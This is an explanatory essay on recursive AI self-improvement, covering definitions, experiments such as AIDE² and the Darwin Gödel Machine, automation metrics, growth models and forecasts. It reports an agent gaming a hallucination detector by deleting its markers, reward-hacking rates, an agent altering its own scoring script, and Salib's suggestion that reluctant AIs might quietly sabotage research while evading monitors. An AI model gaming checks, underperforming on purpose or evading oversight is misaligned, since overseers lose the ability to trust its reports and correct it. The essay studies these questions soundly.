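# Recursive self-improvement in AI: what is technically possible and what institutions permit

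## What recursive self-improvement is, and who has to permit it

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is the use of AI systems to build more capable AI systems, which then help to build the next ones. On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, asked legislators to limit the speed of RSI. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that AI could not yet build its own successor without people but might be able to in the near future. He thought it dangerous for any company to let AI do this.

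His request makes sense only if someone can refuse it. A model's technical abilities determine how much of the work of building models it can do, but whether a developer may let it do that work depends on boards, legislatures, chip suppliers and voters.

### From AI-written code to full RSI

Companies have used AI to improve AI for years, mostly in ways that cause little alarm. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, quotes Amodei's examples of models that make the arithmetic on a company's chips more efficient and models that write code for filtering data. Amodei uses "full RSI" for the opposite extreme, in which a model builds its successor, which builds its own successor in turn, with no human intervention or understanding. Cases between these extremes are also RSI to some degree.

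Not everyone uses the term this way. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, reserves "recursive self-improvement" for a system that designs and develops its successor fully autonomously. Scientific American, reporting on the same essay, allowed for "little human input". Three months later Amodei wrote that RSI was already "starting to happen" across the industry, according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Because the definitions differ, claims from the same year that RSI had begun and that it did not exist could both be correct.

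Favaro and Clark divide the middle of the spectrum into stages. Until 2023, people at Anthropic wrote the code themselves. Then they pasted in snippets from chatbots. From 2025 they used coding agents, which could write and edit whole files. An agent is a model that uses tools in a loop, acting and checking the result until it finishes. By mid-2026, agents were running code and handing hours of work to other agents. The last stage, "closing the loop", is dated "20XX?".

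Writing code is only part of making a model. Someone also has to decide which experiments to run, interpret the results and choose what to try next. AI can take over some of this work while people keep the rest. For example, Anthropic gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model, and asks Claude to make the code run faster while still passing a set of correctness checks. Claude changes the code, runs and times it, keeps what works and starts again from the result. This repeated cycle is a small self-improvement loop, but people chose the goal and the checks before Claude began.

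Automated AI R&D is the wider practice of using AI systems to do the research and engineering behind new models, with more or less human direction. According to an Anthropic essay, the systems doing this work in 2026 lacked judgement about goals. The essay compares the tasks a company gives its staff as they gain experience, from repairing an export button, to finding out why the network slows down under load, to deciding what the team should build next quarter. Claude could do the first two kinds of work but was much weaker at the third. The Indian Express reported in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, also found human researchers still in control at Anthropic in the autumn.

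But "in control" can mean several things. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 papers in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* and sorted loops by who validates an improvement. In the first kind, a person reviews every change. In the second, an automatic signal does the scoring, while people audit the outcomes and decide what to deploy. In the third, a closed loop, the system generates, validates and applies its own changes without human review. Nearly all the papers belong to the second kind, but they note that work inside leading companies is visible only when those companies publish it.

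Besides validation, it matters who specifies the tasks. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, by a writer who works at OpenAI and gives only personal views, uses "weak recursion" for the case where human researchers set the tasks in pursuit of objectives that human managers chose. The technology is then an input to more and better versions of itself, as iron tools helped smiths make more iron. "Strong recursion" would require a technology that plans and executes the development of its successor by itself, and the writer sees almost no evidence of that so far.

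So a developer can give up control over what the system works on or over judging the results. It can also keep people in both roles and still lose control in practice. Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck because Claude produces code faster than people can read it. A reviewer who approves changes without understanding them is involved in the process but has little control over it. This makes "no human involvement" an awkward legal threshold, since a developer could avoid it by having one person sign off.

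*From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) gives an older definition that is stricter in a different way, because it requires a system to get better at improving itself. Engineering a faster kind of memory would count, but buying more memory would not, because it leaves the system no better at improving itself. Running a program repeatedly on its own output does not always lead to continuing gains. In Yampolskiy's example, someone takes a program that optimises other programs for speed and applies it to its own source code. The first pass might make it 20% more efficient and the second 3%, and after a few more there is nothing left to gain. Yampolskiy also distinguishes direct RSI, in which the system makes all the modifications, from indirect RSI, in which humans and software improve the software together. Most of what developers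 described in 2026 was indirect.

### How developers make a model, and what a loop can change

A large language model is essentially a long list of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training sets these weights. In pretraining, the model predicts the next piece of text throughout a huge dataset, and after each prediction an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct continuation more likely. In reinforcement learning, which usually comes later, the model attempts tasks such as fixing a bug, a grader scores the attempts, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

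All of this takes compute, or computing power, which depends on how many chips a developer has, how fast they are and how long they run. Developers use compute to train models, run small experiments and run finished models (inference). The need for inference grows as more work is automated. *Iron Makes Iron* points out that when Claude writes software, designs experiments or generates training data for Anthropic, it uses inference compute, which the leading companies have expanded enormously.

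A self-improvement loop can most easily change the scaffold, the program around the model: its instructions, tools, stored memories, and the code that controls what it does next and when it stops. Chen and colleagues call this the harness and note that an agent can edit it. An agent that keeps forgetting to test its work could add a standing instruction to do so, which would improve every later session. Such a change takes minutes, needs no training run, and leaves the model's weights unchanged.

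A loop can also change the training data or the training procedure. A model can write practice problems and attempt them, a checker can throw out the wrong answers, and the developer can train the model, or its successor, on what remains. The model can also improve the code that runs the training. These gains persist in the weights. According to Chen and colleagues, self-training works where a machine can check the answers, as in mathematics and programming, but degrades elsewhere.

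The largest change is to the design of the next model: its architecture, size, data mix and the research ideas that go into it. AI systems do the work of a research group at this stage, and the benefit goes to a new system rather than the one that did the work. Small experiments can suggest that a design is promising, but testing it properly requires a full training run, which uses a great deal of compute. Full RSI would mean that a model handled this whole stage, including choosing what to aim for.

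Every self-improvement loop needs what Chen and colleagues call an evaluator, which decides which changes count as improvements. It may be a proof checker, a suite of software tests, another model acting as judge, or a person. They treat the evaluator as the main limit on the field, because a loop keeps any bad change that its evaluator wrongly accepts. Their central distinction also depends on the evaluator. It separates bounded self-refinement, which improves a system against a fixed, outside standard, from open-ended RSI, which lets the system change the standard as well. Once the system can do that, a rising score no longer shows that it is better in the sense its developer originally meant.

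Whether a regulation covers the loop depends on which of these things is being changed. A rule about large training runs would cover a new design but not an agent that rewrites its own scaffold. Amodei's proposed waiting period would instead restrict how a developer uses a finished model. For some weeks, the company could not use a much more capable new model to improve later ones.

### The four sources of permission

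Institutional permission is the consent, formal or tacit, that a developer needs from its own governance, the state, suppliers of compute and power, and the public. Much of it is tacit. A company needs formal approval to sell a new drug, but an AI developer can use a new model for its own research (internal deployment) without a launch or customers, and without any outsider's agreement unless a rule requires it. Permission then means only that nobody has objected, perhaps because nobody outside the company knew.

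Company governance means a developer's executives, board and safety policy. Through them, a developer can stop a loop by not starting a training run or by keeping a finished model away from research work. Anthropic did something close to both in 2026. According to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, it postponed pretraining its next model from November to January and delayed the full internal deployment of a frontier model (one at or near the highest capability that exists at the time). The company chose these delays and could have ended them at any time.

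Law can stop a loop by requiring approval for a training run or for internal use of a model, and by punishing developers that proceed without it. Amodei wants governments to have the power to block internal training and deployment as well as commercial releases. Lifland agrees, but he expects disputed judgement calls because the science of risk assessment cannot yet settle such cases. ETV Bharat reported in *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the Trump administration had encouraged AI companies to police themselves on safety.

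Suppliers of compute and power can stop a loop by not delivering. A chipmaker can turn down an order, a government can refuse an export licence, and a utility can decline to connect a data centre. Anthropic's essay names chip fabrication and grid expansion as possible limits on progress, but these are shortages, which could limit progress even if everyone consented to it. In practice, shortage and refusal are hard to separate, because a shortage gives whoever allocates the supply a say in who gets it.

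Public acceptance covers voters, customers, researchers and the developers' own staff. It can stop a loop mainly by influencing the other three, as when voters demand a law or engineers refuse to do the work. Fist and Khan report in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* that more than 1,300 employees of American frontier companies signed an open letter asking the government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Some distrust is directed at the developers rather than the technology. After Anthropic's June essay, the AI researcher Gary Marcus called its talk of a pause "cost-free" rhetoric ahead of a share offering, Outlook Business reported in *Anthropic Says AI Can Build Itself, Asks Rivals to Slow Down*. People who distrust a developer may never form a view of the loop itself.

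A refusal stops only the developers it applies to, so a company's board can stop only its own company. Favaro and Clark concede that a pause by a single laboratory would mainly change who was in the lead.

### Possible, allowed, advisable

Arguments about RSI often conflate three claims that need different kinds of evidence: that the loop is possible, that institutions will allow it, and that they should. Experiments and measurements bear on the first. The second is a prediction about how institutions behave under pressure, and the third is a judgement about risks and benefits.

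Forecasts tend to merge the first two. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported Jack Clark's estimate of a better than 60% chance that a model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028. Taken literally, that is a forecast of an event, and the event needs both a capable system and a developer that goes ahead:

P(it happens) = P(it is possible) × P(a developer goes ahead, given that it is possible)

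If the product is Clark's 60%, someone who puts the second factor at 80% must put the first at 75%. With a second factor below 60%, the product falls short of Clark's figure even if the first is 100%. Readers can't tell from the product alone how much restraint the forecaster expected.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says that full RSI may be less than a year away on a naive extrapolation, but that the laboratories could choose to stop or others could stop them.

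Amodei, *Iron Makes Iron* and Lifland would all forbid a company to hand its research over to a model today, but they disagree widely about the ordinary, human-directed acceleration that was already under way in 2026. Amodei wants to prevent full RSI but calls a halt to AI development "infeasible and undesirable". *Iron Makes Iron* supports laws that would keep people in real control of AI companies. It opposes any ban on using AI as an input to better AI, partly because safety research depends on that use. Lifland wants to pause AI R&D as soon as possible and use the time to seek an international agreement.

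Fist and Khan, who write for the Institute for Progress, a think tank, similarly divide the case for slowing down into three claims: companies are close to fully automating AI R&D, doing so would be seriously risky, and building the option to slow down is a good response. Someone could accept the first two and reject the third, for instance because they expect rivals to ignore a limit. Fist and Khan favour cheap preparations now because they are unsure whether the first two claims will prove true.

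The claims affect one another. Developers would reach full automation through partial automation, so limiting today's human-directed loops would also delay the point at which full RSI becomes possible. Technical progress, in turn, makes restraint harder, because the more research a model can do, the more a developer gives up by holding it back and the greater the threat from competitors that don't hold back theirs.

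## How close the technical loop is

By late 2026, AI systems could run small self-improvement loops for days without human help. In September, one team directly tested whether an improved system was also better at making improvements, but the result was inconclusive. Developers also reported that AI was doing a fast-growing share of their research. Whether this leads to full recursive self-improvement depends on how much each improvement helps produce the next, and there is little evidence on that.

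### Propose, run, score, keep or discard

The idea of a program that rewrites itself is older than language models. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design, can change any part of its own code once it has proved that the change will help. Such proofs are generally impractical, as Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues note in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), so later designs test changes instead.

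The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues built in 2025, is a coding agent that edits its own scaffold. In each round, the program picks a version from an archive of earlier ones, favouring those that scored well and have few descendants. That version reads the logs of tasks it failed, proposes a change to its own code and writes it. The changed agent then attempts tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports in open-source software that checks each fix by running the project's own tests. If the changed agent can still edit code, the program adds it to the archive with its score; otherwise, the program discards it.

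After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, another coding benchmark, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The improvements were mundane, such as better tools for viewing and editing files, and making several attempts before choosing one. The agent could rewrite its tools, instructions and workflow, but it could not change the weights of the model it ran on, the benchmark, or the rules for choosing parents. In a side experiment, Zhang and colleagues scored agents on whether they had stopped making up the output of tools they never ran. One agent got a high score by deleting the markers that the detector relied on.

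AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced the same year, improves other programs. Gemini models propose edits to a piece of code, an automatic evaluator runs and scores each edited version, and the best versions become starting points for more edits. A rule it found for assigning jobs to machines recovers, on average, 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. It also made one component of Gemini's training code 23% faster, which shortened Gemini's training by 1%. Since AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, this is a partial feedback loop, but a 1% saving in training time does very little to speed up the next round. AlphaEvolve could revise some of its own prompts, but its models, search procedure and human-written evaluators stayed the same.

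Anthropic described a similar loop in October 2026. Claude Mythos 5 designed quantum circuits, got feedback from an automated evaluator and tried again, with no human input between rounds. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that some of the circuits beat published designs by a factor of ten or more. The better circuits did not make Claude better at designing circuits.

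Srikanth and colleagues applied this kind of search to the research agent itself. They work at Weco AI, a company that builds such agents, so they have a commercial interest in the result. Their system, AIDE², has two nested loops. In the inner loop, a research agent receives some code and a number to improve, such as the accuracy of a small model, and edits the code repeatedly until it has spent a fixed sum of money. In the outer loop, another agent reads the research agents produced so far and their grades, then rewrites the best one. The system tests the rewritten agent on training models, solving puzzles like those in programming contests, and improving the scaffolds of other agents. It averages the scores into a grade and keeps the rewrite only if the grade beats the current best.

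Two features of the design make the result more believable than a rising score alone. The research agent sees one score while it works, but its grade comes from held-out data it never sees, so it can't tune its solutions directly to the grade. Every version also gets the same budget, so a better grade can't come from a larger budget.

The main run lasted eight days. The system accepted seven of 99 proposed rewrites, and the best agent's score rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's own production agent, the product of two years of human work, scored 0.749 on the same tasks. In two further runs, the system accepted two and four rewrites. The final agent matched or beat the production agent on four benchmarks not used in selection, including one in weather forecasting. An agent from the middle of the run did better than the final one on two of the four, so the later rewrites did not help everywhere.

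The starting agent always built on its best attempt so far and reread its entire history at each step. The final agent instead divided its effort among five strategies and read a short summary of its history. This made a typical prompt between seven and about fifty times shorter, depending on the benchmark, which allowed more attempts. The final agent also had a lower rate of reward hacking, which means raising a score without achieving what the score should measure. On a separate set of tasks, the rate fell from 55% to 32%, compared with 39% for the production agent, even though nobody had selected for a lower rate.

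The final agent also patched a scoring script that had crashed on every test case whenever one failed. Srikanth and colleagues point out that the agent repaired the broken evaluation when it could have exploited the fault. That is somewhat reassuring, but the agent still altered code that helped determine its own grade, and the design depends on the agent being unable to change how it is graded.

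The models and the rule for accepting a rewrite stayed fixed, with Gemini 3 Flash running the research agents and Claude Opus 4.7 running the outer loop. Most importantly, Weco's human-built production agent did the rewriting throughout the main run. Each accepted rewrite produced a better research agent, but none of these agents took over the job of improving research agents.

Srikanth and colleagues tried that separately, in what they call the ignition test. They put the agent discovered in the middle of the run in charge of the outer loop and compared it with the production agent in the same role, with three runs of 50 steps each. The average final grades were 0.780 for the discovered agent and 0.782 for the production agent. The discovered agent got close to its final level after about 20 steps, while the production agent needed about 40, but three runs are too few to tell whether that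 was luck. More runs would have cost too much. Yampolskiy's stricter definition requires a system to get better at improving itself, and the experiment doesn't establish whether this one did.

### What developers count

The loops inside the leading companies are larger, and outsiders know less about them. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judges existing evidence insufficient to measure or forecast automated AI R&D. Access to that evidence depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies", according to CSET's *When AI Builds AI*.

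The best-known figure is that Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines of code that Anthropic merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. This figure covers only production code and probably understates Claude's share, because the tracking has gaps and the remainder includes code that other software generated automatically. It is a weak guide to how fast research is going. Engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic calls that multiple "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the real figure was somewhat lower, partly because METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

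In September 2026 Anthropic published a measure closer to research, the R&D Automation Index. It uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3 the AI does large chunks of work under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Raj reported in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above.

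None of the work reached AL5. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes that level as one where a system would notice a problem, decide what to do about it, and build, test and deploy a solution without a person. Press accounts sometimes blurred the difference between AL5 and AL4, where a person still chooses the task. Ghaffary's Bloomberg report, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, described that quarter of the work as "driven by" Claude.

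The index is a prototype. Anthropic built it from Slack messages and other internal records, and acknowledges using its own models to make the ratings. The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is too large for that method alone to explain, but outsiders can't check how the models rated a given task.

OpenAI announced on 6 September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI defined this milestone itself and relied on its own measurements to judge that it had reached it. People still direct the work and set the priorities. The restriction to well-defined tasks is important because defining the task is often the hard part of research.

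The share of tasks that AI does is also a poor measure of how much it speeds up research. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that Anthropic cites, the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the speed of the whole. If the 26% of work that Claude leads took no time and nothing else changed, research would go only 1.35 times as fast (1 divided by 0.74). Suppose instead that AI made 90% of the work ten times faster and did not speed up the rest. A 100-day project would then take 9 + 10 = 19 days, a speed-up of about five times, and the last 10% of the work would take more than half of that time.

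### The part that remains

Claude is worst at choosing what to do, but its results are very strong when someone else has set the goal. Anthropic tests how much Claude can speed up the code that trains a small model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster in May 2025, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. Anthropic warns that the speedup depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that it should not be read as a speedup of real training.

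In another experiment, Anthropic asked a group of Claude agents to work on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant doing no better than the weak supervisor alone, and 100% meant matching a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97%, using about 800 hours of combined agent time and $18,000 of compute. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric. Their method also did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

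Anthropic also tried to measure judgement directly. It collected 129 moments from real research sessions at which the human researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed models each session up to that point, and asked for the next step. A separate Claude that knew how the session had ended compared the suggestion with what the researcher did. Mythos Preview won 64% of these comparisons, and a model from five months earlier won 51%. The improvement between models is evidence of better judgement, but the 64% means little on its own because the researcher had chosen badly in every case. On 127 other moments, where the researcher's choice was already strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time.

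Good next steps do not guarantee good research. An agent could do all the engineering in a project and still reach a conclusion that an expert would reject, and counting completed tasks would not reveal that failure.

If automation were already feeding back strongly into AI development, the pace of progress should have risen. Anthropic's September 2026 system card, the document it publishes about a model's abilities and risks, reported no sustained doubling of the pace. Two months later, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (ABC News, 2026) reported one group's finding that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as a year before. Both could be right, because a doubling that began in the summer would have been too recent to count as sustained in September. More people and more chips can also double the pace without any help from AI.

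Anthropic argues that large gains may not require full research judgement. Ideas on the scale of the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, come years apart, and most progress in between consists of scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Claude is good at that work. This is a reasonable argument that acceleration can continue with people in charge, but a much weaker one that a system could take over the research completely, because someone still has to notice when incremental work has stopped producing progress.

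### When each gain speeds up the next

A simple growth model makes the disagreement more precise. Let A stand for the level of a developer's software, meaning how much its AI systems can do with a given set of chips. Let L stand for the amount of research effort. Then

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · L^λ

The left side is the speed at which software improves. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how well extra research effort converts into progress. Doubling the effort doubles progress if λ = 1, but adds less if λ is below 1, for instance because researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β = 0, a given effort always produces the same percentage improvement. The larger β is, the more that percentage shrinks as software advances.

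Now suppose AI does all the research. Software that is twice as efficient lets a developer run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so L is proportional to A. Putting A in place of L and dividing by A gives the growth rate:

(dA/dt) / A = A^(λ−β)

If λ/β is greater than 1, the growth rate rises as A rises, and each doubling takes less time than the last. If λ/β equals 1, growth is exponential. If λ/β is less than 1, software keeps improving, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

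Davidson, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, explained the same condition without symbols in a September 2023 talk at Anthropic. In his example, one AI researcher writes three papers in three months, and these double the efficiency of its software, so two AI researchers now fit on the same hardware. If the next doubling needs four papers, the two researchers finish it in two months, which Davidson calls "Foom". If it needs eight papers, they take four months, which he calls "Fizzle". Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress slows only if the effort per doubling grows by more than a factor of two.

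In the model's terms λ is 1, because twice the researchers write twice the papers, and each doubling takes 2^β times the effort of the one before. Four papers after three gives β ≈ 0.42 and λ/β ≈ 2.4. Eight after three gives β ≈ 1.42 and λ/β ≈ 0.7. If both patterns continue, the doublings take this long:

| Doubling | λ/β ≈ 2.4 | λ/β ≈ 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 3 months | 3 months |
| 2nd | 2 months | 4 months |
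| 3rd | 1.3 months | 5.3 months |
| 4th | 0.9 months | 7.1 months |
| Total for ten | just under 9 months | about 12.5 years |

In the accelerating case, doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings would fit into nine months. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues call this hyperbolic growth in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (2026). No real process reaches infinity, and they expect frictions to bend the curve into an S-shape at some point, but they say nobody knows where that point lies for AI research.

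Small changes in the exponents can reverse the outcome. If β stays at 0.42 but λ falls to 0.4, doubling the number of researchers raises progress by only about a third. The ratio is then just below 1, and progress gradually slows instead of accelerating.

The available measurements do not settle which case is right. Davidson described an Epoch AI analysis of algorithms for ImageNet, a standard image-recognition benchmark. Researchers doubled the algorithms' efficiency between 2012 and 2014 and again between 2014 and 2016. The second doubling took slightly less than twice the effort of the first, which puts λ/β barely above 1. Davidson stressed that the data are very noisy and that image recognition may be a poor guide to more general systems.

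A ratio below 1 would not rule out a dangerous burst of progress either. When AI first takes over the research, the amount of effort jumps. Davidson estimated that the chips used to train such a system could run 40 million forward passes a second, each producing the next piece of text. If it took a thousand passes to match one second of a researcher's thought, that would still equal 40,000 researchers working around the clock, compared with the hundreds of people then working at the frontier of the field. Progress could be ten times faster for a while before diminishing returns slowed it. A year at ten times the preceding decade's rate would make training algorithms about 10,000 times more efficient.

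### Compute for experiments

The model above leaves out the large amount of computing power that AI research needs for experiments. Researchers test an idea by training AI models with it, which takes chips and time however many researchers there are. Davidson calls this the strongest objection to a software explosion, although he does not think it decisive.

One way to model research effort is as the square root of AI labour times a fixed stock of chips for experiments, which gives the two equal weight. Doubling the AI labour then multiplies effort by only about 1.4, which halves the effective λ. In Davidson's optimistic example, λ/β drops from 2.4 to 1.2, and growth still accelerates. With the ImageNet figure, it drops from about 1 to about 0.5, and growth slows. If labour cannot substitute for experiments at all, extra AI researchers can only wait for chips.

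Davidson suggests several ways to get more from the same chips. An AI researcher with plenty of time could find subtle bugs before an experiment starts, watch it constantly, stop it once the answer is clear, and analyse the results far more thoroughly than busy people do. More efficient software also reduces the compute needed for an experiment of a given size, which restores part of the lost ratio unless the experiments have to grow along with the models. Some gains need few large experiments. Better prompts, tools and scaffolds came mostly from people thinking about how to use existing models, and AIDE² found gains of this kind in eight days.

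Even that search ran into the limit, because evaluating the candidates took more compute than proposing them. The ignition test remained undecided because extra runs were too expensive. Srikanth and colleagues say that automating the search moves part of the bottleneck from expert engineers to compute.

Retraining also causes delay, because many improvements help only once a developer has trained a new model, which can take months. Davidson replies that when progress is rapid, developers can use some of the efficiency gains to shorten training. With software 10,000 times more efficient, a developer could train for one month instead of three and still get most of the benefit.

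Assuming a fixed stock of chips is pessimistic for the loop, since developers keep buying more. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra hardware, grows about tenfold a year. They multiply 1.5 for better chips, 2.5 for larger investment and 3 for better algorithms. Measured in doublings, algorithms account for a little under half of that growth. The rest depends on factories and budgets, which a self-improving model can't expand faster by reasoning alone.

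### When experts expect it

Some of the earliest predicted dates come from extrapolating trends. Anthropic reports that the length of software tasks a model can complete half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person, has been doubling about every four months. It was about four minutes for a model from March 2024 and 12 hours for one two years later. If that continues, models will be able to complete tasks that take people weeks in 2027. METR, which makes the measurements, can no longer measure the best models reliably with its current tasks. The measurements also track how well models finish tasks that someone has specified, which is the part of the work AI already does well.

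Mowshowitz's naive extrapolation put full RSI less than a year away, though he allowed in *AI #195* that superintelligent AI researchers might not arrive that soon. Clark put the chance of a fully automated successor at about 30% by 2027 and about 60% by the end of 2028, The Decoder reported in May 2026. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but it may miss that target.

In a broader survey in 2023, the research group AI Impacts asked 2,778 AI researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their combined answer gave a 50% chance by 2047, provided that nothing disrupts science in the meantime. This is much later than Clark's date, but the two are compatible to some extent because a system could automate AI research long before it could do every task. The survey is also old by the standards of the field, and the same question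 had produced a date of 2060 just a year earlier.

The forecasts are too far apart for an average to be useful. People who expect research judgement to improve the way coding did will forecast a date near 2028, while those who expect it to need a new idea can defend a date decades later. The 20% result on strong human choices supports the later date for now, but the steady gains from model to model support the earlier one.

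### Whether a capable system would want to

All of these forecasts assume that a system able to improve itself would do so. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, questions this assumption. He uses words such as "want" and "fear" as shorthand for how a goal-seeking system would act, without claiming that it has feelings.

Salib starts from the standard argument that advanced AI threatens people. A very capable system could have almost any goal, and whatever it is, staying in operation and gathering resources will usually help. It is also hard to give a powerful system exactly the goals its maker intended. Salib observes that this argument also applies when the maker is an AI. If an AI builds a more capable successor with different goals, it has created a rival that can beat it.

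Salib thinks an AI would find it hard to pass its own goals on to a successor. Suppose an AI is trained to make paper clips and rewarded only for the clips it makes itself. A successor with a copy of that reward would compete with it for metal. Sharing a single reward would not solve the problem, because a system can learn to pursue something other than what its training rewarded. The original might have learned to value bending metal, while the successor might discover casting and value that instead. In one experiment, researchers trained an AI to open chests with keys in an environment where keys were scarce. When they moved it to one with plenty of keys, it kept collecting keys it could not use. To pass on its actual goals, an AI would have to locate them among billions of weights, which people don't know how to do.

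Salib expects AI systems to be able to recognise this danger before they can improve AI, and to improve AI before they can reliably align a successor, because each ability is harder than the last. Most people can understand the danger, few can advance AI research, and nobody has solved alignment. A system at roughly human level would therefore see the risk before it could remove it, and would hold off on improving AI. Salib predicts that progress would plateau there, "at least if the AIs have their way". If alignment turned out to be easier than he thinks, the AI could proceed safely by its own standards, but people would probably have solved alignment too.

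The most direct reply to Salib's argument is that the loops of 2026 do not depend on what the system wants. People at Weco started AIDE², chose its tasks and set its budget, and people assign Claude its work at Anthropic. Salib accepts much of this. He excludes tools that have no awareness of their own goals from his argument, and he grants that people could push AI past human level. His argument concerns a system that decides for itself, so it gives a company that has decided to go ahead little reason to slow down.

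His argument is also weaker for some kinds of improvement. Training a successor creates new goals that might conflict with the old ones. An agent that rewrites its own memory or search procedure keeps the same weights, so the risk of such a conflict is much lower. On this view, a cautious system might improve its scaffold but be unwilling to train a replacement.

A deeper objection is that a system may not care whether its goals survive. Salib assumes something like a maximiser that cares about future outcomes, because the classic argument for self-improvement does. A model that mainly tries to do what its developer asks would lose nothing by building a successor on request. Developers also have a strong reason to train models this way, since they would probably retrain one that refused to do AI research.

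Such training could also teach a reluctant model to hide its reluctance. Salib suggests that AIs opposed to further progress might put bugs in researchers' code, spoil their data or produce results that lead nowhere. He counts this as a possible benefit for humanity, but a developer would struggle to tell it from ordinary failure. In August 2026 about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, Raj reported. An automatic monitor checked every action and blocked about one decision in 47,000, and people reviewed about 50 of the most serious cases a week. An agent that quietly ran slightly worse experiments than it could have might never be among the cases people reviewed.

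## What forecasts of self-improvement assumed about permission

People have predicted self-improving machines since the 1960s. Most argued at length about whether such a machine could work and wrote little about who would allow it. Early writers assumed nobody would object, or that objections would fail. Governments play a larger part in forecasts from the 2020s, but most published dates still don't account for the possibility that someone might refuse permission.

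### Good and Vinge

The classic account of recursive self-improvement is *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), by the statistician I. J. Good. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, so such a machine could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He thought someone would probably build the first one within the twentieth century.

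Good did not discuss permission, because he thought people needed the machine. His paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building one early. Gizmodo notes that people who quote him usually leave that sentence out. His section headings cover information retrieval and a theory of meaning, but not government or law. He did think the machines might make "useful political and economic suggestions", in a line reproduced by Roanoke College. His one condition was that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to control it.

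Good at first saw no reason to withhold consent, but he later changed his mind about the outcome. In autobiographical notes from 1998, which James Barrat quotes in *Our Final Invention* (2013), he suspected that "extinction" should replace "survival" in his opening sentence. By then he thought that withholding consent would not work, because international competition would keep people from preventing a takeover by machines.

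The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge had already argued for the second position in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He expected greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030. He wrote that progress would continue even if every government understood the threat and feared it, because each advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage. Passing laws against such advances, he argued, "merely assures that someone else will get them first".

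If Vinge was right, a ban changes who builds the machine first, but it can also delay it. If the leading developer is two years ahead and stops, the others may need two years to reach the same point, or longer if they relied on copying the leader. A delay of that size hardly mattered to Vinge's forecast, which spanned 25 years, but it matters much more in a debate about waiting periods of a few weeks. His argument also depends on there being a rival who wants the machine, can build it and is outside the law's reach, and he didn't show that one would always exist.

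### Yudkowsky's changing strategy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 to work on self-improving AI, treated consent as a practical problem. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) described how to build a seed AI, a program that starts less intelligent than a person but can redesign itself repeatedly. He wanted one built by 2010, and preferably by 2005, so that it would arrive before nanotechnology weapons could wipe out humanity.

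His list of ideal circumstances included rich supporters in Silicon Valley, chief executives who did not object, supercomputer vendors who believed in the project or would "turn a blind eye", and "no interference from politicians". He doubted the project could stay that quiet, so he also planned for being refused permission. His plan was for supporters to oppose regulation and, if that failed, evade it. They would keep copies of their work in several countries and be ready to move to Australia or China. If necessary, contributors could work anonymously and submit encrypted code. He had already dropped a plan to run the final program on computers across the internet, mainly because such a public target would attract protest and regulation.

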